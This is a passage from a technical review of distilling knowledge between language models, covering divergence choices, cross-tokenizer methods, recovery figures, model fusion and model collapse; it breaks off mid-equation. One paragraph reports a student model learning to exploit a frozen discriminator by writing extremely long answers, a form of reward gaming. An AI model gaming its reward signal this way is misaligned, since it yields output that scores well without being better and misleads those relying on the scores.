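In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues found that reverse KL made students' text less diverse and gave unstable training signals where the teacher was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the best divergence depends on the task. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which forward and reverse KL led to the same result after enough training. That can happen only if the student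 can match the teacher exactly, which makes both divergences zero.

On-policy training has a more serious limitation for pooling knowledge, because the teacher rarely scores tokens that the student rarely writes. Suppose the student's probabilities are 0.98 for flu, 0.019 for fracture and 0.001 for meningitis. It will nearly always write "flu", and the teacher's score will lower that probability without indicating which token should replace it. According to an analysis that Song and Zheng describe, such a step raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the student's existing probabilities. "Fracture" therefore gets 19 times the boost that "meningitis" gets, even though the teacher gives "meningitis" 35 times the probability of "fracture".

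Comparing the full sets of probabilities would reveal the better token. A common alternative is to train the student on the teacher's text until it sometimes produces the right kind of answer, then switch to on-policy training. If only the teacher has encountered a fact, the student usually has to learn it from text or full probabilities before scoring its attempts helps much.

The teacher can also become less reliable on text it wouldn't have written. In a study of mathematical reasoning cited by Song and Zheng, a teacher completed a student's partial solutions less accurately as those partial solutions got longer.

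### What access each procedure needs

| Procedure | Who writes the training text | What the teacher's owner must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-label | The teacher | Finished text |
| Soft-label | The teacher, a person or another model | Probabilities for many possible tokens at each position |
| On-policy | The student | A running teacher that can score the student's text throughout training |

A developer can save soft labels in advance and then switch the teacher off. The labels don't need to cover the whole vocabulary, which may have more than 100,000 tokens. In Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues' *CSD* (2026), keeping only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each position lowered the student's average score by 0.74%, and keeping 16 lowered it by 1.74%. In ordinary on-policy training, the teacher has to keep running because the student generates the text during training.

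Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can use all three procedures. Companies that sell access to their models often provide only text, which rules out the standard on-policy methods, as *SODA* (2026) points out. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes the same restriction for models that carry out tasks on the web.

Researchers have still found ways to train on the student's text. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model, called a discriminator, to tell the teacher's responses from the student's. They rewarded the student for responses the discriminator scored highly, and kept training both models. When they froze the discriminator instead, the student learned to exploit it within about 300 steps by writing extremely long answers.

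Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and raised its score for chat responses from 50.0 to 52.1. Ordinary training on the teacher's text raised it to 50.6, and the teacher itself scored 51.7. This is good evidence that their method improves on plain imitation, but weaker evidence that the student acquired GPT-5's abilities, because the student started only 1.7 points behind the teacher.

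*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses the same problem by using rubrics to give feedback on the student's current responses. With either method, the student receives a judgement of its whole response rather than the teacher's probability for each token.

### When the models use different tokenizers

Soft-label and on-policy distillation compare the two models' probabilities token by token, which normally requires a shared tokenizer. Models from different developers usually have different tokenizers, which use different lists of tokens and split the same text in different places. The tenth token in one version may be part of the twelfth in the other.

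Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Alignment*, use the example of a teacher for which "Bread" is one token and a student that needs two, "Br" and "ead". Suppose both are predicting the first item on a bakery's price list. The teacher gives 0.60 to "Bread", 0.15 to "Brioche" and 0.25 to "Cake". The student gives 0.50 to "Br" and 0.50 to "Cake". After "Br", it gives 0.80 to "ead" and 0.20 to "ioche". The probability of a whole word is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

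| Word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 0.60 | 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 |
| Brioche | 0.15 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Cake | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The target for the student's "Br" is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, not the teacher's 0.60 for "Bread" alone, because "Br" also begins "Brioche". After "Br", the target for "ead" is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80, which the student already gives. Training only needs to raise the student's probability for "Br" from 0.50 to 0.75.

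The simplest workaround is to compare only the tokens both models have. In this example the only shared token is "Cake", so the student learns to write "Cake" less often but not what to write instead. Another early method sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest and matches them by rank, ignoring which words they belong to. A student that gave 0.60 to "Cake", 0.25 to "Pie" and 0.15 to "Tea" would therefore match the teacher perfectly.

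### Matching spans of text

A better method finds the places where both tokenizers have a boundary and compares the probabilities that the two models give the text in between. Approximate Likelihood Matching, as Yang and colleagues describe it, uses two numbers from each model: the probability of the text that appears and the combined probability of everything else. For "Bread", it compares the teacher's 0.60 and 0.40 with the student's 0.40 and 0.60. This gives the right overall direction but loses how the teacher divides the remaining 0.40 between "Brioche" and "Cake".

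Yang and colleagues' own method recovers some of this detail by fixing the beginning of the span and varying its last token. If the teacher writes "120" as three tokens and the student as one, fixing "1" and "2" gives ten numbers to compare, from 120 to 129. In the bakery example, fixing "Br" allows a comparison for "Brioche" as well as "Bread". Each option's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and all other probability goes into a remainder so that each model's total is still 1.

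*SimCT* adds short continuations of several tokens to on-policy training. If the teacher splits "happy" into "hap" and "py", and the student splits it into "ha", "pp" and "y", the shortest piece that starts and ends at a token boundary for both models is the whole word. SimCT applies the usual reverse KL loss to such pieces together with the tokens the models share. The researchers prove that no smaller pieces would fit both tokenizers' boundaries, and that combining the chosen pieces into larger ones can only lose information about where the models differ.

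SimCT scores a piece by averaging its tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them, so that a word isn't penalised for having more tokens. This raises the student's score for "Bread" from 0.40 to √(0.50 × 0.80) = 0.63, which is above the teacher's 0.60. The method then rescales the scores over all the candidates. If "Bread" and "Cake" are the only two, the teacher's share for "Bread" is 0.71 and the student's is 0.56, so the correction still raises the student's probability for "Bread", but the size of the correction no longer reflects the actual difference in probability.

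### Working in bytes

Different tokenizers split text into different tokens, but the underlying text is the same sequence of bytes, each with one of 256 values. A teacher's token probabilities can therefore be converted into byte probabilities. An ordinary English letter takes one byte. In the bakery example, "B" has probability 0.75, "r" is certain after "B", "e" has probability 0.80 after "Br", and the last two letters are certain. Multiplying these gives 0.60, the teacher's original probability for "Bread".

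Byte-Level Distillation, which Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, uses this in four steps:

1. Convert the teacher's token probabilities into byte probabilities. The exact calculation has to consider every way of dividing the text into tokens, so the researchers use a fast approximation.
2. Add a second output layer to the student that predicts bytes, alongside the one that predicts tokens.
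3. Train the student with three losses added together: one for predicting the next token, one for predicting the next byte, and the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's byte probabilities.
4. Remove the extra layer.

The knowledge remains after step 4 because both output layers use the same internal state. Learning to predict the teacher's bytes changes the student's weights that produce this state, which also improves the token layer's predictions. Singh and colleagues found the method competitive with more complicated ones on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. No method was consistently best across their tests, and they concluded that distillation across tokenizers was still an open problem.

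*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses bytes without adding a layer. It assigns each teacher token's probability to the longest student token whose bytes begin that teacher token. The probabilities of "Bread" and "Brioche" both go to "Br", which gives the 0.75 calculated earlier. When the student is partway through a teacher token, the method calculates the target probability for the next part, such as the 0.80 for "ead".

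Wang and colleagues also found two ways in which careful matching can go wrong. In one pair of models, the student had a single token for the marker that ends its private reasoning, while the teacher needed three. No teacher token began with the complete marker, so the basic method gave the student's token a target probability near zero, which would have taught the student never to stop reasoning. They fix this by multiplying the teacher's probabilities for its three tokens. In code, the student also began to copy how the teacher's tokenizer splits whitespace, and for one pair the share of programming problems solved fell from 49% to 9%. Leaving out positions that contained only spaces or tabs prevented this drop.

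Liu and colleagues found another weakness in other methods. Once the student has written "Br", it can complete the teacher's "Bread" with either "ead" or a longer token such as "eads". Other methods set a separate target for each token, although how the probability is divided between them depends partly on the student's tokenizer. Liu and colleagues instead train only the combined probability of these tokens.

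They tested several methods on Qwen3.5-2B, a small student, and measured the share of LiveCodeBench coding problems it solved in at least one of two attempts. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the best earlier method reached 18.1% and theirs reached 42.9%. With GLM-Z1-9B, a teacher from another developer, the figures were 25.8% and 35.2%. Each comparison used the same teacher and student, so the student was capable of learning much of what earlier methods had failed to transfer.

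## How much crosses between unrelated models, and what is lost?

Distillation can give an unrelated student a substantial part of its teacher's skill in maths and programming, but rarely all of it. The usual measure is recovery, the share of the initial gap between student and teacher that training closes. In experiments from 2026 that allow the calculation, recovery was mostly between 30% and 65%. Training one student from several unrelated teachers, the closest counterpart to merging, gives weaker results. Much less evidence exists on the transfer of facts than on the transfer of skills.

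### Learning to reason from a teacher's text

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known transfer. The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded attempts. The reward was mostly for correct answers. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on about 800,000 examples. Most of these examples were reasoning solutions produced during R1's development.

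This was hard-label distillation, since the students were trained only on text. They shared neither a base model nor an architecture with the teacher. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses a small fraction of them for each token, while the students use all of theirs.

DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, for more than 10,000 steps, to see whether a model of that size could do as well without a teacher. The scores are percentages on a maths competition (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and coding problems (LiveCodeBench).

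| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The distilled Qwen model scored much higher, but DeepSeek's attempt isn't the limit of what reinforcement learning can do at that size. In March 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B, which it had trained with reinforcement learning, and reported a score of 79.5 on AIME 2024. That comparison isn't clean either, because QwQ-32B started from a checkpoint with some earlier reasoning training that the team barely described. DeepSeek's result does show that training on a teacher's text alone can bring a student of a different design most of the way to a much larger teacher's scores on these tests.

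### Adding the teacher's scores

A teacher from another family can still improve a student that has already learned from text, by scoring the student's answers. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with Llama-3.1-8B, which was first trained on 400,000 examples with solutions by QwQ-32B. The student then averaged 35.1% on six tests of maths, science and programming. On-policy distillation from Qwen3-8B raised this to 40.7%, whereas two methods that match probabilities on fixed text reached at most 35.9%. A pairing with a shared tokenizer gained about as much, but started from a much higher score.

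One of the six scores, the Llama student's on GPQA Diamond, looks odd. It rose from 1.5% before on-policy training to 7.6% after it, but guessing would give 25% because each question has four options. The student was probably not giving its answers in the expected format. Leaving that test out barely changes the average gain, so the main result holds.

In a second experiment, R1 scored the work of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from R1's text. The student's average rose from 48.8% to 52.0%, which suggests that it could still learn more from R1 than it had from the text alone. Niu and colleagues compare students with each other but not with their teachers, and tested no student larger than 8 billion parameters.

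Two other groups report enough scores to calculate recovery. In *SimpleOPD*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) used SU-01, a Qwen-based model that specialises in olympiad proofs, to train Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They also used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to train Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S2-Preview. ProofBench grades written proofs, and AnswerBench checks final answers to olympiad problems. Wang and colleagues used the byte-based method described earlier to train Qwen3.5-2B, and averaged its scores over six maths and coding tests.

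| Teacher → student | Test | Before | After | Teacher | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU-01 → GLM-4.7-Flash | ProofBench | 30.8 | 39.7 | 45.0 | 63% |
| SU-01 → GLM-4.7-Flash | AnswerBench | 69.6 | 72.0 | 77.5 | 30% |
| SU-01 → Gemma-4-26B-A4B | ProofBench | 25.5 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 45% |
| SU-01 → Gemma-4-26B-A4B | AnswerBench | 68.8 | 67.5 | 77.5 | None |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash → Intern-S2-Preview | ProofBench | 21.7 | 39.7 | 52.2 | 59% |
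| GLM-Z1-9B → Qwen3.5-2B | Six tests | 24.7 | 41.5 | 63.0 | 44% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 → Qwen3.5-2B | Six tests | 24.7 | 38.7 | 65.4 | 34% |

Some of these figures may be too low. SU-01 can reason for over 100,000 tokens on a hard problem, but the GLM and Gemma students trained on responses of at most 6,000 tokens. With SU-01 as the teacher, Intern-S2-Preview's ProofBench score rose from 38.8 to 44.5 when He and colleagues raised the limit from 6,000 to 32,000 tokens.

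Other figures may be too high. DeepSeek-V4-Flash both taught one of the students and graded the proofs, so any bias toward its own writing style would have raised that student's score. Wang and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best average on the same six tests they report. They did this for every method, so it affects the comparisons between methods less than the absolute recovery.

How much a student recovers depends heavily on the method. Training on MiniMax-M2.7's text alone raised the small Qwen student's score from 24.7 to 26.4, a recovery of only 4%, compared with 34% for Wang and colleagues' method. A low figure from one method is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge can't be transferred.

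### Keeping what the student already knew

Gemma's AnswerBench score fell even though its proofs improved. This is a problem for pooling, where the student has to gain the teacher's knowledge without losing its own. He et al. suspect the cause is Gemma's tokenizer, which differs more from the teacher's than GLM's does. That is plausible, but two students aren't enough to tell.

In early runs by He and colleagues, the student's responses kept getting longer, and many hit the length limit without finishing, because the teacher's scores made the student less likely to stop. They fixed this by ignoring the teacher's scores for the tokens that end the reasoning or the response, and by adding a penalty, also a KL divergence, for moving away from the starting student. With GLM, a penalty weight of 1.0 gave a ProofBench score of 39.7, compared with 37.2 at a weight of 0.5 and 38.0 at 1.2, so the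 student learned less when the penalty was too weak or too strong.

A student can remain better than its teacher in subjects where it was already stronger. After training on maths with SU-01 as its teacher, Intern-S2-Preview improved from 38.6 to 41.1 on a set of physics olympiad problems, although SU-01 scored only 35.0. Pooling should produce this result, in which the student keeps its advantage in physics while gaining in maths.

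### Are tokenizers what gets in the way?

Different tokenizers block less of the teacher's knowledge than their vocabularies suggest, because most of the mismatch is in tokens that the models rarely use. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*, studied three teacher-student pairs whose vocabularies overlapped by only 39% to 65%. Yet 86% to 97% of the tokens in the students' responses matched a single teacher token exactly. At those positions, the shared tokens carried an average of about 99% or more of each model's probability.

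They trained on the exact matches alone and got these average scores over maths and coding tests:

| Teacher → student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3.2-3B | 27.0 | 32.9 |
| Granite-4.1-8B → Phi-4-mini | 36.6 | 42.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B → Qwen2.5-7B base | 29.6 | 47.4 |

Granite is IBM's family of models and Phi is Microsoft's. A base model without instruction training gained the most, so some of its gain probably came from learning how to answer a question at all.

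Hou and colleagues then added a loss for the spans where the tokens didn't match, and average accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.2 points in all 18 settings they tried. Their added loss was simple, and Wang and colleagues got good results from a more careful treatment. Still, if exact matches cover nine tokens in ten, mismatched tokens are probably not the only cause of the gap that remains after distillation.

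### From transformers to fixed-memory models

All these teachers and students are wholly or mostly transformers. A transformer's attention layers can access every earlier token in a text. State-space and linear-attention models compress the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, which they update with each token. Processing long texts this way takes less computation, and it is a bigger change in design than a different number of layers.

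*RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide, Lu and Cheah, 2025) converted Qwen2.5 transformers with 7, 32 and 72 billion weights into linear-attention models in four steps:

1. Copy the transformer's weights into the new design wherever they fit.
2. Train each new layer to reproduce the output of the attention layer it replaces.
3. Train the whole model to match the transformer's token probabilities.
4. Continue training on longer texts.

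The process used 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of what the original models needed, and the converted models stayed close to the originals on standard tests. But the teacher and student are related because of the copying in step 1. The result applies best to a developer that wants to move its own model to a new architecture without pre-training again. We can't infer from it how well a linear-attention model that was pre-trained separately would learn from a transformer.

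*M1* (2025) comes closer to that case. It converted a small Llama model into a hybrid that mostly uses Mamba, a state-space design, but keeps a few attention layers. It then trained the hybrid on long solutions by other reasoning models, including R1, and finished with reinforcement learning. On maths tests, the hybrid matched transformers of similar size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The reasoning text was therefore useful to a student with a very different design, although the student's general knowledge of language came from the original Llama model.

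A student with a fixed-size memory can't store an arbitrarily long document word for word, so no amount of distillation will let it look up every detail that a transformer could retrieve using attention. The usual compromise is to keep some attention layers, as M1 does.

### Several unrelated teachers, one student

*Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (Wan, Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called FuseLLM, which *Skill Weaving* (2026) credits as the first use of multi-teacher distillation to fuse language models with different structures. It works as follows:

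1. Each source model processes the same text and computes probabilities for every next token.
2. A matching procedure translates these into the target model's vocabulary.
3. For each piece of text, the developer keeps the probabilities from the source that predicted it best.
4. The target model trains on those probabilities and on the text itself.

In *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025) improved step 2 with optimal transport and compared the results with the original method. The sources were Llama-2, OpenLLaMA and MPT, three separately trained models of about 7 billion weights each. Llama-2 was also the starting point for the student. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge, and MultiPL-E tests programming in several languages.

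| Model | Average of six benchmarks | MMLU | MultiPL-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA | 24.7 | 42.1 | 18.1 |
| MPT | 21.4 | 27.8 | 17.3 |
| Llama-2 | 27.6 | 46.9 | 14.6 |
| Llama-2 trained on the same text, no teachers | 27.9 | 47.7 | 14.8 |
| FuseLLM | 28.5 | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 29.0 | 49.4 | 15.9 |

On average, the fused student beats its best teacher, but that teacher, Llama-2, is also the student's starting point, and about a quarter of the improvement comes from the extra training text. The gain on MMLU is also hard to attribute to pooled knowledge, since both of the other models scored lower than Llama-2 on it. They may have correctly answered some questions that Llama-2 got wrong, or soft labels may have been better training material.

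The programming benchmark is the most informative because Llama-2 had the most to gain there, with both other models scoring higher. The student closed 36% of the gap between Llama-2 and OpenLLaMA but still scored below those two other models.

Some losses also don't show up in the averages. Zeng and colleagues identified seven tasks on which FuseLLM had done worse than the original Llama-2, including questions in Arabic and Swahili. Llama-2 averaged 30.2 on these tasks, FuseLLM 26.3 and the newer method 29.0. Training on the text without teachers gave an even lower average of 25.1, so most of the harm probably came from further training and not from the other models. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *From Parameters to Behaviors* that an average can make an unsuccessful fusion look effective, and they recommend reporting how much of each source's ability survives.

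A later project from the same line of work, *FuseChat-3.0* (2025), used four much larger sources from the Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Llama families. It trained small students on the sources' responses and then trained them to prefer better responses to worse ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained an average of 6.8 points over 14 benchmarks, and 37.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, in which another model judges chat responses. Because the gains were concentrated on a test of how good an answer sounds, we should be cautious about inferring how much knowledge moved from the sources to the student.

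More teachers don't always help. In *ACTD*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems with three teachers of 7 or 8 billion weights. The student's score rose from 20.0% to 27.8% with its most helpful single teacher and to 29.0% with all three. The strongest teacher scored far higher, at 56.5%. An older matching method reached 24.5% with its most helpful teacher and 24.1% with all three. Training on a mix of the three teachers' text gave 20.9%, worse than the 22.5% from training on the dataset's own solutions.

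These teachers may have had little to add to each other because DeepSeek had trained all three on the outputs of versions of R1, even though two were built on Qwen models and one on a Llama model. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues gave each teacher a separate body of knowledge and measured how much of each reached the student, which would have tested pooling much more directly.

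Models from different families can also be combined without distillation, sometimes with better results. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) transfers adapters, small sets of weights added during fine-tuning, by aligning corresponding structures in the two networks. Combining Qwen and Mistral specialists in a Llama model gave an average score of 71.3 on information extraction, against 60.3 for FuseLLM, a distillation method. With Llama and Mistral specialists and a Qwen target, the scores were 69.8 and 58.7. Llama models trained separately for each task still set the upper limit.

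This result is serious evidence that weights can usefully cross between model families. But it covers only small additions for narrow tasks, and the distillation method they outperformed dates from 2024. A comparison with on-policy distillation would be more informative.

### What a small student cannot hold

Some of the unrecovered gap comes from the student's size. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on invented facts and found that a well-trained model stores about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a student with 2 billion weights can hold about 4 billion bits, while a teacher with 32 billion can hold about 64 billion. If the teacher is close to its capacity, most of its facts can't fit into the student, whatever the training method.

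The same capacity limit applies when models of equal size pool their knowledge. If ten specialists are each nearly full of facts the others lack, an eleventh model of the same size can't hold all those facts. Merging has this problem too, since a merged model is normally no larger than its parents, so the limit doesn't favor either method. In practice, models share much of what they know, and the new knowledge from a month of work may be small by comparison.

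A stronger teacher can even produce a worse student. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani, Weers and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. Improving the teacher helped the student up to a point, then hurt it. The effect depended on how well the teacher predicted text rather than on its size as such, and the best teacher for a given student depended on the student's size and the amount of training. This may be because a weak student can't fit a very strong teacher's predictions and wastes capacity trying.

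Wang and colleagues' results look similar. They used three teachers for Qwen3.5-2B, including Qwen3-32B from the student's own family. The lowest-scoring teacher, GLM-Z1-9B, produced the best student. This is only suggestive, because the teachers differ in many other ways, including answer length.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that, with enough data and compute, ordinary training on text works as well as distillation. That finding concerns predicting general text, which is plentiful. It is less relevant when the teacher learned something from private experience, because the student has no comparable text to train on.

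### What the prompts don't draw out

Because a distilled student learns only from the inputs someone chooses, it can miss an ability that the prompts never bring out.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote, Infanger and colleagues, 2025) shows that distillation can lose abilities a teacher retains but doesn't show. Unlearning means training a model to stop showing some ability, usually for safety. The ability tends to come back after a little retraining, because most of what supports it remains in the weights. Lee and colleagues trained models to stop using Korean while keeping English, or to stop multiplying and dividing while still adding and subtracting. They then distilled each model into a student with random starting weights. The student learned the abilities its teacher still showed, but restoring the suppressed ability took far more retraining in the student than in the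 teacher. This loss is useful for removing a dangerous ability, but it is a risk when distillation is used to pool knowledge from different models.

The prompts don't have to cover every case, since Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise a 3 from soft labels for other digits. Soft labels from an unlearned teacher carry less of this indirect information because its training has suppressed the relevant outputs, and hard labels carry even less.

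Prompt coverage is a practical problem for the agents in Patel's essay. Suppose one agent spends a month in a company's accounts department and learns that one supplier always lists prices without tax. Maths and coding prompts won't lead it to mention this. The developer would have to generate prompts from the agent's own work records, or ask it to write down what it learned. Averaging weights doesn't require anyone to know what to ask, although it may dilute the lesson until it has no effect.

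### Style without knowledge

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues, 2023) found that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident, well-organised style but were often wrong. Human raters judged about 70% of the answers from these models, which had 1.5 to 13 billion weights, to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and reasoning that the imitation data didn't cover, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. These results contradicted many developers' belief in 2023 that they could match ChatGPT cheaply by training on its answers.

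Gudibande and colleagues found that adding more imitation data of the same general kind didn't help much, while starting from a larger base model did. They concluded that developers should improve their base models instead of imitating a stronger model. But imitation worked much better when the data targeted a particular task, such as answering factual questions.

Later work overturned the broader pessimism. DeepSeek's student models made large gains on tests with objectively right answers, and a fluent style can't produce such gains. The base models were stronger in 2025, the training examples contained long worked reasoning instead of short chat answers, and developers could check many of the solutions. The warning about facts outside the training data still stands, and the reasoning results don't contradict it.

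Even the reasoning gains may involve less new knowledge than they seem to. Li, Cao, Griggs and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 17,000 long solutions and raised its AIME 2024 score by 40 points, to 56.7%. Training on solutions with wrong final answers gave an average accuracy only 3.2 points lower than training on correct ones. Shuffling or deleting the steps reduced accuracy much more.

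A model can learn little mathematics from wrong answers, so the student must already have had most of the mathematical knowledge it needed. It learned to try an approach, check it and go back when it fails, which is valuable and more than a matter of style. But distillation is easier when the student already has the relevant knowledge, so the high recovery on maths tests may overstate how well distillation would transfer something only the teacher had encountered.

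Students can also pick up unwanted behaviour from their teachers. MiniMax-M2.7 reached the length limit on 55% of its answers to one maths competition, and Wang and colleagues found that its students did so more than 60% of the time. GLM-Z1-9B never reached the limit, and its student did so on only 8% of answers to a similar competition.

### Training on model output over many generations

If AI systems keep learning from each other, errors could build up. For example, suppose one text in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and each new model trains on 1,000 random texts by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once a model stops mentioning the disease, models trained only on its text cannot recover it. Common topics last much longer.

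In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov et al. (2024) observed this kind of degradation in several types of model. For the language experiment, they fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the cycle. The models' predictions of real text got worse over the generations. When they kept 10% of the original data in each round, the degradation was minor.

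*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer, Dey and colleagues, 2024) asked what happens if developers add each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it. For a simple model, linear regression, they worked out the answer mathematically. Let E be the error after training once on real data. If every generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is

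n × E

If the data accumulates, the error stays below

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) × E = (π²/6) × E ≈ 1.64 × E

however many generations follow. The terms shrink because the newest data makes up a smaller and smaller share of the total: half in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on. Squaring those shares gives the terms in the sum. After ten generations, the error is 10E with replacement but less than 1.64E with accumulation. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast, with performance falling under replacement but not under accumulation.

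The worst version of this problem occurs only if developers discard their original data, which they have little reason to do. Filtering also helps, because a program that rejects wrong solutions adds information the previous model didn't have. Systems that pool what they learn from customers, experiments or whether code runs also add new evidence each round. The risk is greater for subjects where nobody checks the outputs and for facts that appear in only a few of the original texts.

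## Does distillation also work better when the models share a base?

A common base makes distillation easier but isn't required. When a skill shows in the teacher's outputs, the student's progress depends mainly on how similarly the two models write and on whether the outputs contain anything new to the student. Models with a common base usually write similarly. Unrelated models sometimes do too, and training can make them more similar. A common base matters much more for hidden traits, which a student can pick up from data unrelated to those traits.

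### Matching the student's habits

In on-policy distillation, the teacher's scores help most when the two models consider similar tokens at each point. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, measured this with an overlap ratio. At each position in the student's text, they listed the k tokens that each model considered most likely (16 by default) and counted the tokens on both lists:

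overlap ratio = average over all positions of (tokens on both lists) / k

Suppose k is 4. If the student's most likely tokens are "so", "then", "thus" and "we", and the teacher's are "so", "thus", "let" and "now", the overlap at that position is 2/4, or 50%.

They then compared two teachers for the same student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One was Alibaba's released Qwen3-4B, with its long reasoning switched off. They made the other by applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-4B-Base. The teachers had broadly similar scores on maths competitions, but the student learned consistently more from the second, which overlapped more with the student at the start. The two runs eventually reached similar levels of overlap, but the difference in the students' scores remained.

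The base model can't explain that difference, because both teachers come from the same 4-billion-parameter base and neither shares a base with the student. The teachers differed in their later training. The one that suited the student better had received none of Alibaba's later training, and neither had the student.

A well-matched teacher also needs abilities that the student hasn't already learned. In another test, the student was R1-Distill-1.5B, one of the small models DeepSeek had trained on R1's text. It recovered more than 80% of the gap when its teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a version of the same model after further reinforcement learning. With R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, it didn't improve at all, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL. DeepSeek had trained the 7B and 1.5B models on the same kind of data, so the larger one may have had little to add to the smaller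 one's training.

With JustRL as the teacher, the overlap rose from about 72% to 91%, while in the failed run it stagnated. The tokens on both lists accounted for 97% to 99% of each model's probability, and training on those tokens alone worked about as well as training on the student's whole list. But a high overlap at the start can mean the student has little left to learn. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) reports almost no improvement from teachers whose starting overlap with the student was 85% or more.

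New skills can pass between models with different bases, at least when those models have had similar training. The JustRL result seems to favour a common base, because JustRL descends from the student. But Li and colleagues also tried Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which is R1-Distill-7B after further reinforcement learning. The student gained much more from it than from R1-Distill-7B, even though it is no more closely related to the student.

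### Unlearning by imitation

Li and colleagues also reversed the JustRL experiment, using JustRL-1.5B as the student and its own earlier checkpoint, R1-Distill-1.5B, as the teacher. The student fell back almost exactly to its scores from before reinforcement learning. It fell to the same level when they used R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B.

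This matters for pooling because on-policy distillation pulls the student towards the teacher's probabilities everywhere, including where the student is better. A penalty for moving away from the starting student, like the one He and colleagues used, should limit the damage.

### Preparing a student for an unfamiliar teacher

When the student and teacher match poorly, it helps to start with ordinary training on the teacher's text. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 200,000 responses, trained the 1.7B student on them, and only then switched to on-policy distillation. Compared with on-policy distillation alone, the student's overlap with the teacher was much higher from the start of the second stage, training was more stable, and the final maths scores were better. The comparison favours the two-stage method a little, since that student also had 200,000 more examples to learn from. In a separate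 test, just using the prompt wording from the teacher's own training raised both the overlap and the student's scores.

All of these models come from the Qwen line, so they probably match better than most unrelated pairs. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) compared a pair of models with a common base to a pair from different model families. The models with a common base gave closely matching probabilities to the student's tokens throughout training, while the probabilities from the other pair differed before training began. The first stage is therefore more important for unrelated models, and it may not be enough.

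Gu, Si and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CompassOPD*, with Qwen3-4B as the student. The student kept improving with a teacher from the Qwen3 series but soon levelled off with one from the newer Qwen3.5 series, even though they had first trained the student on that teacher's text. Using a better Qwen3.5 teacher barely helped, as two teachers whose average scores were 16.7 points apart produced students only 0.1 points apart.

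To find out why, they had a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, score the same student text. It agreed with the strongest teacher 70% of the time about whether to make a piece of text more or less likely, despite being worse at reasoning than the student. Much of the strong teacher's signal apparently reflected the style of its model series, which the weakest member shares.

The teacher's score for a token can be split to show this. Let S, R and T be the probabilities that the student, the weak relative and the strong teacher give it:

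log T − log S = (log R − log S) + (log T − log R)

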